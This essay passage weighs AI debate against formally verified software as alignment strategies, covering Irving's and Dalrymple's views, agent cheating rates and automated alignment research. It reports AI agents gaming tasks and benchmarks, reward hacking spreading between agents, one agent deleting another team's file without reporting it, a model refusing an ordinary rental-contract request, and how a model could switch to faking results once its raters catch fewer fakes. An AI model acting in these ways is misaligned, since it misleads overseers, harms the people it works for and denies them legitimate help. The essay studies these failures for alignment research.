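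In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. One explanation is that a solver in a long training run learns how to get past a fixed critic, whereas choosing among 50 solutions gives it no chance to. Arcadia Alignment's main results come from only 28 problems, and the group accepts that a trained critic might matter under greater pressure. The question is important for debate's theory, which relies on both sides playing close to their best. If ordinary criticism provides all the benefit, the experiments support AI reviewers in general more than they support debate.

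The debate rules with the strongest theoretical support have done worst in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to answer questions about long texts. Training led to play that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information, rather than to truthful argument. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theorem and what training can reach.

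That may be right, but the limits of a small model could also explain their result. Each debater had only about a billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability before it was trained. The researchers also trained the estimator to match a stronger AI's verdicts on each sub-claim, rather than through the rewards the theorem describes. Repeating the experiment with a model as capable as DeepMind's would be much more informative.

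### Whether short debates are enough

In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial exchange, whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. He concluded that present experiments do not resemble debates between superintelligent systems. He also said that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, which are one of the obstacles to proving that any current scalable oversight method would work at scale.

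DeepMind's results fit his description. The judge read the whole of each debate, which consisted of a solution, a critique and sometimes a reply. That tests whether criticism helps a judge, but not whether two AI systems can take a question too large for anyone to read and narrow it to a fact that a person can check. Debate was attractive in 2018 because narrowing questions this way would save effort, and large models have not yet shown that they can do it.

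Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more positive about results so far. He told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's original programme, is also optimistic about using AI systems to oversee others, partly because current models are better aligned than he expected.

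Greenblatt's experience is a reason to use simple oversight now, and it weakens the case for funding elaborate debates while short critiques are enough. It doesn't contradict Irving, because the two are describing different stages, and Greenblatt also expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. His experience is encouraging for a funder who mainly wants help from the next few generations of models, but a funder who wants a method for superintelligence still has to rely on theory.

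Even the nearer stage has a difficulty that the mathematics does not show. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that when AI systems do alignment research, training will leave mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. They add that debate may not work for such research because it has no good way to combine evidence that is interdependent. Two experiments that agree because they used the same faulty data should count as little more than one, but a judge who sees only one branch of the argument may never learn that they shared data. Irving and Pfau, who have spent years developing debate, co-wrote the paper.

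### An experiment that could decide it

A convincing test would use questions whose answers the organisers know but the judges cannot check, such as the results of unpublished experiments. One model would train through debates, and another would train with the same judges and amount of computing but without an opponent. The organisers would put new questions to each model, with no debate, and count how many answers were true. Some questions should have a false answer that people find more appealing than the true one. A separate team should also train a debater to produce obfuscated arguments and see how often it wins.

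The organisers would need to repeat the test with stronger debaters and the same judges. The case for funding debate would be strong if the debate-trained model kept its accuracy advantage as the ability gap grew and the obfuscating debater kept losing. If the model won more debates while giving fewer true answers, debate would have failed to help weaker judges reach the truth, which is what people most need it to do.

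A cheaper study could show whether the larger one is worth running. Specialists could take several hundred real claims from AI research, break each into parts, and calculate how many debates it would take to catch a lie under the rules of Li and colleagues. A typical figure of about a thousand would be practical in training. If the figure were a billion, because most claims rest on long chains in which every link matters, debate would need a way to get more information from judges than a yes or no.

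## How far current models can be trusted with the remaining work

Debate still needs better theorems and large experiments, and verified software needs specifications for systems that don't yet have them. AI systems could do much of this work if people could trust them to do it honestly. If frontier models are already well disposed and remain so as they improve, strong guarantees of either kind matter less. Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's original programme, has moved a long way towards this view. Irving thinks good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about superintelligent ones.

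### Dalrymple's change of mind

Transformer reported that in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He explained why in *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, a written dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, whose projects help people coordinate on slowing AI down.

AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had persuaded Dalrymple that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without learning any ethics. Its successor AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. Language models, by contrast, learn to predict a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards them for reaching a goal. Dalrymple now thinks that the most efficient way to gain strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and making them more coherent. He calls goodness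 a "natural abstraction", meaning roughly that different minds would arrive at it independently, much as he expects aliens to have most of our tricks for computing integrals. He thinks the leading models learned it between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Dalrymple accepts that models still often try to deceive their users. He blames training that rewards cheating on coding tasks, and the hostile standing instructions that many applications give a model. He compares a model that grasps a concept but doesn't always act on it to a student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam. With practice, that student improves much faster than one who memorised the rules.

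A second dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, by Vals and davidad (Dalrymple), covers the practical consequences. Dalrymple believes that current models are "in the right basin", so models that reflect on their values and help to train their successors will probably get better, not worse. He therefore favours letting AI systems improve themselves faster. He thinks it is too late for a pause, because freely available models are already close to dangerous ability in hacking and biology, but he still calls a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

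He is still interested in proof despite this. He says people should trust models to mean well but not to avoid mistakes, and that formal verification helps remove the mistakes and deceptions that remain. He wants well-disposed AI systems soon, partly so that they can rewrite critical software in verified code before other AI systems attack it. On this view, ARIA's second thesis is a better investment than its first, because verified software makes use of trustworthy models, while the gatekeeper was a way of managing without them.

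Dalrymple's figure of 5–8% covers only extinction. He thinks lasting human control of the far future should be avoided, so a funder who considers losing control a disaster in itself would need to add the chance of that to the 5–8%.

### What talking to a model can establish

Dalrymple says his confidence returned over the previous year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He thinks existing benchmarks measure goodness poorly and question-and-answer tests don't measure it at all. He also thinks someone with more than a thousand hours' experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

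Alfour objects that long conversations with a model also train the user. They change the user's associations, taste, and sense of whose reactions to imagine when thinking. People who get nothing intelligible from chatbots give up on them, so the experienced users who remain are a biased sample. Dalrymple agrees that users change and adds that models adapt to people even faster. This seems to strengthen Alfour's point, since a model that adapts to a user will tend to look good to that user whatever the model's values are.

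An expert might learn little from such a conversation. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a good model would impress an expert 95% of the time and a merely agreeable one 90% of the time. An expert who started out 50% confident that the model was good, and was then impressed by it, should become only 51% confident. The conversation is useful only if an agreeable model would often fail to impress the expert, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

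Alfour would give more weight to a study that put models in many realistic moral situations and classified what they did. He points out that nobody has data on what Claude would do with much more power. Dalrymple concedes that his evidence is not of this kind. He says he would have avoided language models if his own judgement had been the priority, and he recommends that some people avoid them as a precaution.

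Dalrymple also has experimental evidence, which is stronger than conversation. In the experiment described earlier, a model trained to write insecure code began to express admiration for dictators, so bad traits are evidently linked in models. Dalrymple takes this as a sign that good traits are linked too. Irving agrees, and told 80,000 Hours about an OpenAI paper in which training on good behaviour led to other good behaviour. They disagree about whether the link will survive much heavier training, in systems that people can no longer check.

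### Above and below human level

Irving gives an example from Go. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a good amateur, found that playing too many games against much weaker players had the same effect on him. In AI training, the weak opponent is the person or model that supplies the reward. Some bad moves that failed while the AI was weaker than its judge start to win once it is stronger.

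A model can switch abruptly from honesty to faking results even if its abilities improve smoothly. If it gains 1 point for a faked result that its raters miss and loses 3 points for one they catch, faking loses points on average as long as the raters catch more than a quarter of the fakes. When they catch 99%, the average result is −2.96, and training strongly rewards honesty. If a more skilful model gets the detection rate down to 20%, the average becomes +0.2, and the same training rewards faking. Years of good behaviour while the detection rate was above 25% would have given no warning of this switch.

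Irving has seen training generalise badly. In about 2022, his colleagues at DeepMind had a chatbot, Sparrow, that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when answering factual questions. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, replied that a more capable model would never make that mistake. Irving thinks better models may well generalise better, but he does not want to rely on it. He mentioned that a recent Claude model had refused to help with his rental contract, treating the request as a possible cyberattack. These are anecdotes too, and Sparrow was much weaker than any current model, so they only modestly support his view.

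Optimists have a second argument, which does not require goodness to be a natural abstraction. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He expects progress to stay smooth, so that no new model gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also values iteration, but he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not yet superhuman. Iteration helps only if people notice the failures, so in the example of the faked results, the failures that matter are the ones the raters miss.

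Rohin Shah, Irving's former colleague at DeepMind, offers another reason for calm. He argues that developers mostly train models on tasks that last a week, or at most a month, and that models will not learn to seize power because that strategy can't work in so short a time. Irving calls this "completely wrong", because a plan that takes years can consist of week-long pieces, and one of those pieces can be writing the plan.

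### Cheating rates in late 2026

Counts of actual misbehaviour are more informative than impressions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

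In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in the same month, in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more of the results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Such large differences are partly good news, because they suggest that developers can reduce cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute drew a similar conclusion from its own tests. It thinks that training methods, including alignment training, have a substantial effect on cheating, and that raw ability alone does not explain it.

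Newer models do not always do better, however. The institute asked models to find a hidden piece of text on a computer system without going outside set limits, and gave each model 475 runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists the results for three successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. These differences could be due to chance, so they show no clear improvement.

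The cheating rate also depends heavily on the task. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time, The Next Web reported. On impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat 45% of the time, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Alignment researchers often do not know whether their problem has a solution, so the higher rate may better predict how an AI would behave in their job. Asking models about their cheating afterwards is little help, because they described it as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked.

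Agents may cheat more when they work in teams than when they work alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

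This matters for both programmes, since each plans to use many agents that build on one another's work. ARIA's shared database would record both failed and successful attempts. A false proof in that record would do little harm, because the checker would reject every copy. But a trick for satisfying a badly written specification would pass each time, and other agents could learn it from the record.

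The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from a remark about higher-stakes settings. The inference is reasonable. Irving likewise sees no strong argument that a model which cheats in small ways would become good once it could do something terrible. The reverse inference, that a model which rarely cheats on low-stakes tasks can be trusted when the stakes are higher, is much weaker. Testers count only the cheating they recognise, and a model that cheated only when the stakes were high could also score 0.8%. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to supervise a model, while a low one mainly shows that the model is useful for work that somebody will check.

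### Research with a score to improve

AI systems already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in small language models, such as deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to two days.

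The researchers made the score hard to cheat. For each fault, they used three to five benchmarks and took the geometric mean of the results, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers also held back one benchmark that the agents did not know about.

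For all ten faults, the leading method outperformed the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

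Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers could catch this because they had fixed the rules and benchmarks in advance. They distinguish their problems from ones that are hard to supervise, and give scalable oversight, the field that includes debate, as an example of a hard-to-supervise problem.

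### What a proof checker leaves to people

Resolution argues that theory is the easier part of alignment research to automate. An AI that proposes a theorem can try to prove it, and a computer can check the proof, which provides a reliable reward for success and filters out false progress. "A proof is worth a thousand experiments", the founders write. When they launched in June 2026, their most striking example was AI's recent disproof of the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane.

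Google DeepMind's agents showed a similar strength on a larger scale when they wrote proofs about Signal's code without supervision, and Lean checked the proofs. AI that can do both kinds of work should also be able to help with theorems about debate.

But in both cases, people had decided what to prove before the AI began its proof. Erdős had stated his conjecture precisely, and people had approved the specification for Signal. Few alignment questions are stated that precisely, and Resolution's founders acknowledge that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. For example, the first version of the theorem about prover-estimator debate was false because it used a faulty definition of a stable argument. A proof checker would have rejected the proof, and the authors would have known to look for the mistake. But a checker could not have determined whether the corrected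 definition fits the arguments that AI researchers actually make, and the theorem's usefulness depends on that fit.

Chen and colleagues' agents made good progress on experiments that had a clear score, which also complicates the contrast between theory and experiment. Bowkis and colleagues draw a better distinction, between "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on what counts as success, and "fuzzy" ones, where they cannot. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp, while deciding what a result implies about a future AI is fuzzy. The researchers argue that human judgement on fuzzy questions is often wrong in systematic ways.

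Their warning about interdependent evidence matters most when there is a lot of it. Take ten sound papers, each of which makes it half as likely, in terms of odds, that the next model is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

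0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%,

or about 50 times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it. AI researchers that share their training are especially likely to share a mistaken theory, and they can produce papers faster than anyone can work out what the papers have in common.

Most sciences eventually correct such errors through experiments and observation. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments ruled it out. Bowkis and colleagues point out that with a dangerous AI, the experiment that exposes the error may be its deployment. Under the plan they criticise, each generation of AI also helps decide whether the next is safe. If each decision had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in ten generations would be about 40%.

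AI that is good at proofs helps verified software more than it helps debate. Once an engineer has settled the specification for a firewall, proving that the program meets it completes the work, and the firewall protects users as soon as they install it. People still have to get the specification right, but for a firewall this is much easier than defining a good argument.

A theorem about debate is only part of the case for using it. Someone must also judge whether real arguments satisfy the theorem's assumptions and whether training will reach the equilibrium it describes, and those judgements are fuzzy. Debate is meant to produce trustworthy AI judgement on fuzzy questions, but its supporters would need that judgement to finish developing the method. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming.

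AI mathematicians could still save debate researchers a lot of wasted effort. Li and colleagues proved that no rules of a certain kind can do much better than theirs, which experiments could never have shown. If AI systems could settle such questions in days, theorists would soon know which versions of debate were worth testing, and people could spend their time on the definitions.

### Two years or ten

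Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is 2028 or 2029, two to three years from 2026. His main uncertainty is whether models will become good at fuzzy tasks as well as checkable ones. He expects them to, without any great leap in generalisation. AI companies can see roughly where their models fail, and they have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on data that fills the gaps. Models are also getting better at producing this data themselves, for instance by turning written records of how people did a job into exercises.

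Reed thought this could take ten years. Useful data on running a company or an election campaign is scarce, and each attempt takes months or years. Irving accepted that Reed might be right and said he hoped so. He also admitted that, as a researcher, he might be too impressed by how well models do research. But he replied that planning skills carry over from one field to another more than people expect.

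ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, so its tools should exist before superintelligence even if Irving is right, and each verified component is useful by itself. Resolution hopes to reach full size in mid-2028, by which time superintelligence could already be arriving if his forecast is right. A half-finished case for debate might still improve how companies train their models, but it would not justify much confidence in the result. If there are ten years left, theorists could test their definitions against several generations of models, and ARIA or a successor could return to the grid and other physical systems. A short forecast therefore favours verified software, though only for the dangers that software can address. Debate would be no less necessary under that forecast, but it would be less likely to be ready.

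### Who would pay for a slower method

Developers must also be willing to use a finished method. Irving thinks that alignment methods that work may take "2–10x" as much time or computing as those that don't. Debate could easily fall within that range. If a critique, a reply and a verdict were each as long as the answer, training by debate would generate four times as much text as training on the answers alone.

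A method that makes training twice as slow adds three months to a run that normally takes three months. One that makes it ten times as slow adds 27 months, which is most of the time Irving thinks is left. A company could keep to its schedule by buying ten times as many chips, if it could afford and find them. In a close race, a developer might accept a three-month delay but would almost certainly refuse a 27-month one.

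Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, doubts that companies will make AI systems safe enough without regulation. According to Transformer, he said in December 2025 that companies would have to make them "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

Verified software avoids most of this problem. The work of producing a proof comes before anyone uses the program, and the proof does not slow the program down. The buyers are banks or grid operators that want protection, not companies racing to train the next model. But all the leading companies in that race have to adopt debate, because one superintelligent system trained without it could cause a disaster.

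Irving wants to slow the race and thinks governments should have started already. He thinks even a pause of a few months would let developers use methods they could not otherwise use. Dalrymple feels a similar urgency but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he expects dangerous open models to spread during any pause and wants well-disposed systems ready to defend against them. When he attended the 2023 Bletchley summit, he strongly supported international governance, but he now sees little hope in it. Irving is less pessimistic. He thinks the agreement of fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and the leaders of a few countries, would be enough.
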